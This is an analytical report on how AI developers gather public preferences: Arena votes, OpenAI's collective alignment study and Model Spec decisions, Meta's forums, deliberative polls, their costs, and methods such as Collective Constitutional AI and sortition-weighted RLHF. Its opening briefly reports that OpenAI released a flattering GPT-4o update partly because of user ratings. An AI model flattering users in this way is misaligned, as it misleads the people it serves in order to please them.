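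A developer can release whichever private version of a model did best in users' votes on Arena, then advertise its score. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o partly because of users' ratings, although those users were judging answers rather than whether the model was ready for release.

Before a poll result can change how a model behaves, a developer has to turn it into a rule and the rule into training data. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training can lag behind changes to the text. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has adopted a public proposal before any user could notice a difference.

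### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OODA Loop reported that OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to collect public input and "encode" it in its products. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes in unusual detail how a developer turns people's preferences into written rules.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer. They could also add their own criteria. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best response, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the study, the prompts came from parts of the Model Spec that people could reasonably dispute,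 such as the rules on fairness, erotica and political manipulation.

Participants did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI tested whether they agreed with it by having its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

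Participants' rankings largely fitted OpenAI's rule that a chatbot should be objective by default. This result is relevant to whether a chatbot should give its own opinion about abortion. But participants were ranking particular answers, so some may have preferred the objective one because it was better written.

The 80% is also hard to interpret. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had already learned what people tend to like. Researchers could test this by having the model rank the answers without the Spec. If it still agreed with participants 75% of the time, the written rules would have added only five percentage points.

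OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a reasoning model analyzed them, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read a million people's responses, so OpenAI would need more automation to consult that many.

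The automated method is also partly circular, because it keeps a new rule if the rule brings one model's rankings closer to people's. A different model might apply the same rule differently. OpenAI notes this problem and says that finding out what participants thought of a proposed rule would require going back to ask them.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it set aside

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the study couldn't measure. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give matching summaries of the main decisions.

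| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | Clarified an existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work |

The adopted change made little difference to what the chatbot was allowed to do. According to OwnYourAI, the old text already permitted "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows content for a broad audience regardless of the political topic or who it concerns. That wording appears in the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October, so outsiders can confirm that the company kept its promise to add it.

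Under this rule, a user can ask for a persuasive speech against abortion bans, but not for a letter meant to persuade a particular demographic group. The Spec gives the example of a letter persuading 32-year-old Black men to support such bans. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters tells the chatbot how he plans to vote and asks it to change his mind. The chatbot should offer neutral information and general arguments for the other candidate, but not arguments tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

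This example helps explain why OpenAI overruled the participants. Someone ranking four answers to the father's request sees one man who wants help, not a campaign sending the same request a million times with different personal details, so she may well prefer the answer that best fits his situation. OpenAI says the study revealed individual preferences on specific prompts, which don't necessarily account for such wider effects.

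OpenAI's objection that participants hadn't considered the risk of tailored political content is a good reason not to adopt the proposal immediately, but it is also a criticism of the study's design. OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again, as the organisers of a deliberative poll would have done. If most had still wanted tailored content, the company could no longer have made this objection.

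Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. Refusing tailored content a few months later was consistent with this, since a company can limit a risk without measuring it. But outsiders could more easily judge whether the risk outweighed participants' wishes if OpenAI still ran and published those tests.

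The proposal to allow erotica for adults fared better. OwnYourAI notes that participants' support matched a position OpenAI already intended to take. The survey may have encouraged that plan. By October 2025, the company had said it would allow erotic content, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, describes its chief executive defending the decision against critics.

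OpenAI clarified a rule it already had, declined a proposal it thought dangerous and later announced a change it had already wanted. None of these decisions shows that participants persuaded the company to do something it opposed. Participants may have had more influence on smaller points of wording, where a company has less reason to resist.

The public also has the least influence over the strictest rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes that would apply at higher levels of its hierarchy of instructions. The rule against targeted political manipulation is at the top, where neither users nor developers can override it, while any user can change the chatbot's default tone by asking. This approach protects the safety rules from a passing majority, but it also gives public input the most influence over behavior that individual users can already change.

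### What the study left out

OpenAI acknowledges the study's limits. Participants had to be able to read English, although they could write their reasons in their own language. The company chose the prompts, which shaped the feedback. Participants also judged each issue in isolation, so they could support erotica, for instance, without having to consider children's safety or the risk that some users would come to rely emotionally on a chatbot.

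OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants broadly shared and left their disagreements for future research. That makes it easier to write one set of rules, but it avoids the hardest cases. If Indian and Dutch participants had wanted opposite things from a chatbot on abortion, there would have been no shared preference to adopt, and the company's existing rule would have stayed in place.

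OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals. A participant who ranked a blunt answer about a politician above a vague one may have wanted more candour or may have disliked that politician. Neither reason necessarily means they would support a rule about political content aimed at broad audiences. OpenAI accepts that its interpretation may not match what participants meant, and that relying heavily on automation may make the process seem less legitimate because people find it harder to follow.

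OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can look for proposals it missed, but they can't reconstruct the internal review, where the company weighed proposals against its other concerns. The public has no vote on the final text of the Spec. OpenAI says that anyone on its staff may suggest a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the text.

OpenAI gathered another set of rankings for its January 2026 follow-up, from 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Hitzig and colleagues used the rankings to test criteria that people had written for good answers, not to amend the Model Spec. Two months later, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

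### Meta after its forums

The results of Meta's forums are harder to trace into its products. Democracy Technologies, which observed the October 2023 event, reported that Meta had not agreed in advance to any specific follow-up and would review the results internally before deciding what to do. Some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them or whether their answers would affect its chatbots.

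Kris Rose, then Meta's head of governance insights, told the outlet that "the commitment is very real". He accepted that people would want proof that a company was committed to using the results. Outsiders can verify that Meta published the results, held more forums and joined a wider programme with other companies, but none of this shows that any product changed.

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, written after he left Meta, Rose (2026) points to the programme's growth across the industry as its achievement and does not credit it with a particular change to a chatbot. He also writes that companies and governments saw many early attempts at public input as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from core governance. He doesn't say whether he includes Meta's forums among them, but he was in a good position to know how such projects fare inside a company.

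A product could match participants' wishes even if the forum had no influence on it. For example, a company would probably avoid having its chatbot say in every answer that it is a bot, whatever participants thought. A more useful test is whether the company follows a result that would go against its interests, such as participants' wish for chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance. Meta could show that the forum had mattered by publishing what it had planned before the event, what it did afterwards, and its reasons for any difference.

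### Colorado's law and other public decisions

The October 2025 deliberation on Colorado's AI act took place while the state's legislators still had time to reconsider the act. In August, they had postponed it from February to June 2026. They later replaced it with the narrower law before it took effect.

It is unclear whether any legislator used the poll. Rose worked with the same Stanford lab and favours public consultation, so he would have reason to mention a success, but he cites the repeal only as a sign that policymakers are struggling to keep up with technology. This is weak evidence that the poll had little influence, though there is no stronger evidence to the contrary.

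Even if participants had wanted a narrower law, the match would be weak evidence that the poll influenced legislators, who also hear from companies, campaigners and constituents. A reference to the poll in a committee hearing would be stronger evidence, as would an amendment that followed participants' opinions on a detail no organised group was pressing for. Legislators also had a legitimate reason to give the poll limited weight, since only 52 participants came from Colorado.

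A result is more likely to matter if the government already has a way to use it. According to Democracy Technologies, deliberative polling helped bring about constitutional changes in Mongolia. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then the minister, credited an online consultation process called vTaiwan with half a dozen laws and regulations, including rules on Uber. Tang had championed the process, and a consultation can't pass a law by itself. But Tang also said that Taiwan used vTaiwan's software, Polis, "very regularly", so officials had practice in working with the results. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, had a single poll run by a university in another state.

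Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that ordinary polls give only a broad indication of how people might judge different proposals. This vagueness makes the polls easier to set aside, since a legislator can vote for almost any bill and claim to be following the public.

### Does consultation make a decision legitimate?

Defenders of consultation argue that companies are making decisions that affect everyone while elected bodies move slowly. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) defend giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist, also advised OpenAI's public-input programme. Rose thinks the complexity of AI, pressure from industry and a lack of expertise can stop governments from acting. He wants the public to set the values and priorities, and experts to work out how to put them into practice.

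The case for consulting the public is especially strong for people who can't vote where the company is based. A Nigerian who uses Meta's chatbot can't vote in American elections, and her own government may have little leverage over Meta. If Meta consults a random sample of Nigerians, she still has no control over the company, but someone with similar concerns may at least be heard.

Rose also argues that consultation rebuilds trust. He cites Tang's finding that new digital tools, together with changes in the government's values and communication, raised Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. It is difficult to say how much of this increase came from consultation, because Taiwan's change of governing party in 2016 and its successful handling of the start of the Covid-19 pandemic could also have raised trust.

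In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against broader public participation in decisions about AI. He thinks the case for it is weak because many of these decisions don't need the democratic justification that participation is supposed to provide. He also argues that broader participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that create injustice and can lead the public to overlook moral problems. In his view, it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic.

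The charge of duplication fits Colorado fairly well, since the state already had a legislature that could change the law and voters who could remove its members. If the poll had been binding, a few hundred unelected people would have overruled them. Because it was only advisory, it did no such harm, and legislators could have learned something from it that they hadn't learned from lobbyists or ordinary polls.

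The charge is weaker against OpenAI because no public body decides for the company's users around the world whether a chatbot may tailor a political argument to them. Himmelreich could reply that governments should create one, and a regulator with legal powers would be more accountable than a survey. But until such a regulator exists, if the company doesn't consult the public, its staff will usually decide alone.

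OpenAI's study does support his worry about moral oversights, since participants never had to weigh tailored persuasion against mass manipulation. Giving participants better information could reduce that problem, but it would demand more of them. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's 2023 participants received a 50-page briefing and attended two sessions of about three hours. Some people can't spare that much time, which is one way participation can create injustice.

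Other critics support participation but doubt that the people in charge will listen. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, writing in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay collection *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, warn that online platforms can attract participation without giving people real influence unless institutions commit to it. The researcher Canning Malkin told Democracy Technologies that government bodies rarely approach deliberation as neutral parties, and that they limit what it can achieve before anyone selects the participants. Meta's teams set the topics for the company's forum together with Stanford.

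A consultation can also benefit a company without changing any decision. Rose writes that involving the public would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". A company that mainly wants those benefits can get them by making people feel heard. It may even use the consultation to argue that regulation is unnecessary, which would replace an accountable decision with consultation. Meta's and OpenAI's published accounts don't show that either company has done this, but they contain too little information for outsiders to rule it out.

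People who take part may want accountability, which a company can't provide just by consulting more people. After OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project held a public-input exercise with Americans, Tang said that participants wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users, according to another transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. This was an early reading, as the report was not yet finished.

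### Commitments made beforehand

According to Democracy Technologies, governments usually make a formal agreement with participants about what will happen to the results, but often promise only to "consider" them. Some have then done little or nothing. Voters can put pressure on a government that ignores its own consultation, whereas a company's users can do little except complain or leave.

A company could commit to a specific response before it sees the results, but it would have to define the question and the counting rule carefully. After Meta's 2023 forum, for instance, a company that had promised to follow "the public's preference" could have justified either telling users once that a chatbot is a bot or reminding them repeatedly.

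A company that promises to act on a deliberative poll would also need to set a threshold that chance alone is unlikely to reach. With 393 participants and opinion evenly split, the margin of error is about six percentage points once small-group effects are included. The company might therefore promise to act if at least 56% of participants support a proposal after deliberating. A lower result would mean only that the poll had not found a clear majority in favor, not that the public opposed the proposal.

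Exceptions are reasonable if the company announces them before the study. OpenAI could have said that it would not allow tailored political persuasion, whatever participants wanted. Participants would then have known which of their answers could affect the rules, and critics could have objected if the exceptions covered everything important. When a company announces an exception only after seeing the results, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting users or avoiding an inconvenient answer.

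Meta has made a firmer commitment to its Oversight Board, which rules on whether the company should remove posts or suspend users. The board is funded by a trust that Meta can't revoke, and Meta has pledged to carry out its decisions on cases it leaves entirely to the board, unless doing so would break the law. Meta can still reject the board's recommendations. Critics objected when it did not follow one to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, after he posted threats of violence.

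Rose suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" as a possible step from public input towards public oversight. A similar body could commission deliberative polls on chatbots, choose the questions and decide whether the company had kept its promise. Its independence would depend on who appointed the members and whether the company could cut off their funding. A company might agree to such oversight for a few contested rules, such as how its chatbot handles abortion, while keeping control over the rest of the product.

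Lawmakers could go further by requiring large developers to respond to such a poll within a fixed time and to publish their reasons if they reject a result. Companies would still make the final decision. A regulator could also run the poll itself and use it to write binding rules. That would come closer to Himmelreich's proposal, because voters could hold the government responsible for the regulator's decisions.

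## What do the methods cost, and can they be combined?

With $100,000, a developer might buy about 175,000 comparisons from paid annotators, collect several million votes on an open platform, or hold one small deliberative poll. These figures are rough because companies rarely publish what they spend. Nearly every number below for the poll is an assumption.

### What $100,000 buys

Paid annotation is the easiest method to price. Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour, and in 2025 it usually charged companies a 42.8% fee on top. At the $12 rate, an hour of work costs $17.14, so a two-minute comparison would cost 57 cents.

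The figure of two minutes per comparison is a guess. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. At five minutes each, the budget would buy only 70,000 comparisons. Pay also matters. Annotators for Meta's Community Alignment earned $28 to $90 an hour. If the vendor took no profit, the budget would buy 107,000 two-minute comparisons at the lowest of those rates and 33,000 at the highest.

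Published estimates vary just as widely. The Skywork project puts its cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, while *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 based on the reported cost of a 2022 dataset. Simple labels are cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying $416 for 5,000 judgements of whether a comment was hateful, or about 8 cents each. Buyers can no longer use Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to the service's *Pricing* page.

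An open platform pays for computing instead of judgements. A search found no published cost per vote. Suppose generating two answers costs one cent and half the visitors who see them vote. Each vote then costs two cents, and $100,000 buys five million votes. Long answers from the most expensive models could easily cost ten times as much, which would cut the total to 500,000 votes. The estimate also leaves out staff and the cost of attracting visitors. Yupp, for example, raised about $25 for every user it signed up, though it didn't spend all the money.

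The search found no published total for a deliberative poll on AI either. Involve's *How much do participatory processes cost?* says the cost usually depends on factors such as participants' pay, the venue and whether the organisers hire facilitators. As a rough guide, New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that a citizens' assembly in Boulder, Colorado, pays each participant $1,000, and that another in Oregon received $300,000 in private funding.

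An online poll over one weekend should cost less. If the briefing, experts, surveys and analysis cost $50,000, and each participant requires $200 in pay for eight hours, $100 for recruitment and $25 for a matching member of the control group, a $100,000 budget covers about 150 participants and 150 controls. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, or nearly ten once small-group effects are included. With Boulder's $1,000 payment, the same budget would cover only 44 participants. Because half the money goes on fixed costs, doubling the budget to $200,000 would triple the number of participants to about 460.

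A developer that wants to reach many people rather than collect many comparisons could pay 11,700 annotators, about 75 times the number of poll participants, for half an hour each. It would learn what they choose, but not what they would think after hearing opposing arguments.

AI judgements are cheaper still. *Human or Synthetic?* puts the cost of generating and labelling a pair with AI models at one to two cents, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many new projects skip human data altogether. But quantity alone doesn't help much. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, and most of the gains came from the small share of pairs that people had verified. Developers also can't learn what the public wants from AI labels unless somebody has already asked the public.

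### Costs that the developer doesn't pay

If each of the five million votes takes a minute, visitors give the platform about 83,000 hours. At $12 an hour, that time is worth $1 million, ten times what the platform spends. Visitors get free answers in return, and would have spent some of that time reading them anyway.

Participants in a deliberative poll give up a weekend, and those with children may have to pay for childcare unless the organisers cover it, as Boulder does. Donors sometimes pay for the event. Porticus and the Skoll Foundation were among the supporters of a national poll on democratic reform, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*. Paid annotators also do unpaid training and spend time waiting for tasks.

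| | Paid annotation | Crowdfunded feedback | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| What $100,000 might buy | 175,000 comparisons | 500,000 to 5 million votes | 150 participants and 150 controls |
| Speed | About five weeks at the pace of Meta's annotators; over a year at Skywork's | Depends on traffic | Six or seven months from event to results |
| Number of questions | Thousands, chosen by the buyer | Potentially millions, chosen by users | A few dozen |
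| Depth of reasons | A few sentences, if the buyer asks | Usually none | Hours of discussion |
| Fitness for training | Direct | Direct, after filtering | Someone must first turn the results into examples |

No method does well in every row, so researchers have tried to combine them.

### Public votes as training rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles that members of the public had written. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model, rather than an annotator, chooses between answers by applying a list of principles called a constitution.

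For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online voting tool, to agree or disagree with statements about how a chatbot should behave. Once they had voted on 30, they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes in all. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

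The software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group but 50% of the smaller agree with a statement. It has 80% support overall but scores 0.48. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would have become a principle.

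*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a large group can't outvote the smaller one, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. It also tends to drop whatever divides people. If the two groups had disagreed about whether chatbots should take sides on abortion, neither answer would have become a principle.

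The researchers reworded the successful statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

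| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo, from human raters) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo, from human raters) | 0 | 22 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. A 22-point lead means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution 53% of the time. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

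The public model also seems to have declined to give political opinions more often than the other model, but it was readier to answer factual questions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This seems to reflect the public's emphasis on objectivity, though the researchers had picked prompts they expected to bring out differences. They did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. Participants voted without a briefing or a discussion, so their principles may be first reactions.

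### Choosing annotators by lottery

A developer can instead keep ordinary paid comparisons and change whose comparisons count. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used sortition, the random selection that organisers use to fill citizens' assemblies. They started with the 1,394 usable annotators in the PRISM dataset and set quotas to match American adults on seven characteristics, including religion, education and employment. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members.

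Many different panels could meet the quotas, so the researchers used a lottery designed to make the lowest chance of selection for anyone in the pool as high as possible. For example, if a pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of 20 needs eight graduates and 12 non-graduates, each graduate has a 10% chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 60% chance.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "Soft Panel", they kept everyone's comparisons but weighted them by each person's chance of selection, so a non-graduate in the example would count six times as much as a graduate. Averaged over many draws, each person has the same influence under both methods.

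They then trained small Llama models and asked them 3,000 questions based on the public constitution from the 2023 experiment. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they fitted the constitution's principles, which reflected what Americans had asked for. Among the largest models, with eight billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat the one trained on everybody's unweighted comparisons 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model beat it 52.0% of the time. The rankings don't show how the answers changed on a particular subject, such as abortion.

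Better representation probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the Soft Panel would then have done nearly as well as the Hard Panel, and it did much worse. Sana and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model saw each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the full-pool model saw each of its 57,750 twice. To check whether this repetition explained the result, they trained the Hard Panel model for fewer steps, and it still came first. But they drew only one panel for the main experiment, so luck may have played a part.

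Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, because the researchers filled quotas based on US demographics with annotators from around the world. A retired Catholic in Manchester may fill the same quota as one in Ohio but want different things from a chatbot. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so human judges would make the result more convincing.

Applying sortition after the data is collected is wasteful, since the Hard Panel discards 90% of the paid comparisons. A developer collecting new data could save money by setting the quotas before hiring annotators.

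### Asking annotators for their criteria

OpenAI's CoVal dataset adds reasons to paid comparisons. It contains the criteria from the company's Model Spec study, some ready-made and some written by participants, along with participants' ratings of them from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, and the core version keeps at most four that are popular and compatible with each other.

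Hitzig and colleagues score an answer by adding up points for the criteria it meets. In the full version, each criterion adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give "present both sides" an average of +6, it adds 6 × 2 = 12 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated +10 adds 10 points, almost as much. They then divide the total by the highest possible score.

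In a test of the scores, 982 people compared new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores worked about as well for newcomers as for people who had written the criteria. They matched the crowd's averaged ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs, because averaging smooths out individual disagreements. A developer could therefore use the criteria to predict which answer a group will favour, but not to predict one user's choice with much accuracy.

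The core version drops most of the criteria but predicted rankings as well as the full version. Dropping criteria makes it easier to read but can hide a disagreement. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the American economy, participants gave positive average ratings both to presenting arguments on each side and to taking "a clear, one-sided stance", but the core version kept only the balanced approach. The full version is therefore more informative about whether a chatbot should give its own opinion.

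CoVal's participants worked alone, so nobody could ask them what they meant. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) added a group discussion. Students at MIT and professionals in India tried a chatbot that taught history, labelled the values they saw in its answers, and then met to agree on which mattered most. Both groups complained of "bias", but the professionals mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students meant the treatment of race and culture. A developer who only counted labels would have missed this difference. It was a small pilot with unrepresentative groups, and the researchers did not train a model on the results.

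### Discussions run by AI

A deliberative poll might be much more useful to developers if thousands of people could take part. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI could make this affordable by prompting people to reflect, summarising their contributions and keeping discussions civil. Each extra participant would then add mainly computing costs, which have been falling by roughly a factor of ten each year for work of the same quality.

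Stanford's online platform already moderates discussions automatically and limits speakers to 45 seconds each turn, according to democracy.community. But cheaper moderation does little to reduce the largest costs in the budget above. Paying 10,000 participants $200 each would cost $2 million, even if the moderator were free. Organisers could rely on volunteers, but would lose the representative sample that makes a deliberative poll worth its price. A larger poll would still represent small minorities better and let more of the public hear the arguments.

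Enríquez, Pei and Pentland also work on DELiberationIO, a platform that asks users about their views and shows them what others think. Washington, D.C., used it in July 2025 at a public meeting on AI in government, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). Pei told the newspaper that AI moderation seemed to help large groups produce better results. This is the team's own assessment, and the team says it is still building the platform.

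AI might also help people who find formal debate difficult. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) suggests that a language model could turn a personal story into the kind of argument that officials take seriously. But the model might change the person's point or leave it out.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise public opinion. The researchers collected written opinions from Americans and scored how well the models' summaries covered each person's view, using a small model they had trained on people's ratings of earlier summaries. They then asked 1,000 people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes their lives, and asked whether respondents thought most Americans disagreed with them.

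Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size doesn't explain the result. The gaps are modest, though, and the scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). Some people who felt they were in a minority also wrote vaguely, which would make their views hard for anyone to summarise.

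Organisers can avoid rewriting people's opinions by choosing a few of their actual statements. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that choosing the statements with the broadest agreement can also erase minorities. One alternative is a rule called justified representation. If 1,000 people take part and the report has room for five statements, then in any group of 200 who all approve of the same statement, at least one person must approve of something in the report. The other 199 could still approve of nothing in it, so the researchers also tested a stricter rule that divides participants evenly among the chosen statements. No method was best on every measure, but their own version of the stricter rule gave the best balance between proportional representation and variety.

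### A direct comparison

A search found no study that used two of the three methods to ask the same population the same question. Sana and colleagues come close, because they checked models trained on paid comparisons against principles from a public vote. But the people, the questions and the task all differed, so the study can't show whether the two methods would have given a developer different answers.

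Researchers could fill this gap with an experiment on whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on contested political issues when a user asks for it. They would recruit one representative sample of American adults, survey everyone on the question, and randomly divide them into four groups.

- Paid annotators would compare answers about abortion and similar issues, one taking a side and the other laying out the arguments. The answers would be equally long and well written, and would take each side equally often.
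- Members of the open-access group would get a free chatbot that offers two answers to whatever they ask. They could vote as often as they liked, or never.
- The deliberative group would spend a weekend with a briefing, small-group discussions and experts.
- The control group would only answer the surveys.

At the end, everyone would answer the original question again and choose between the same 20 pairs of answers. The first survey would show how people who used the free chatbot differed from those who ignored it. The final survey would show whether people choose answers that fit the principle they endorse. Suppose 65% of the control group say chatbots should stay neutral, but most of them pick the answer that takes their own side on abortion. A developer that relied only on comparisons would then build a chatbot that breaks the rule its users say they want.

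To have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the deliberative group and the controls, the researchers would need about 480 people in each group. On the earlier assumptions, those two groups would cost a little over $200,000. Paying 480 annotators for half an hour's work each would add only about $4,000. The open-access group would have to be larger, because many of its members would never vote.

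If all the methods gave similar answers, developers could use the cheapest for questions of this kind. If only the deliberative group endorsed different principles, the researchers would need to know whether its members also chose different answers about abortion. If both the principles and the answers changed, a developer would have good reason to pay for deliberation before training a model. If participants endorsed a new principle but chose the same answers as before, the developer would still have to decide whether to follow the principle or the answers.
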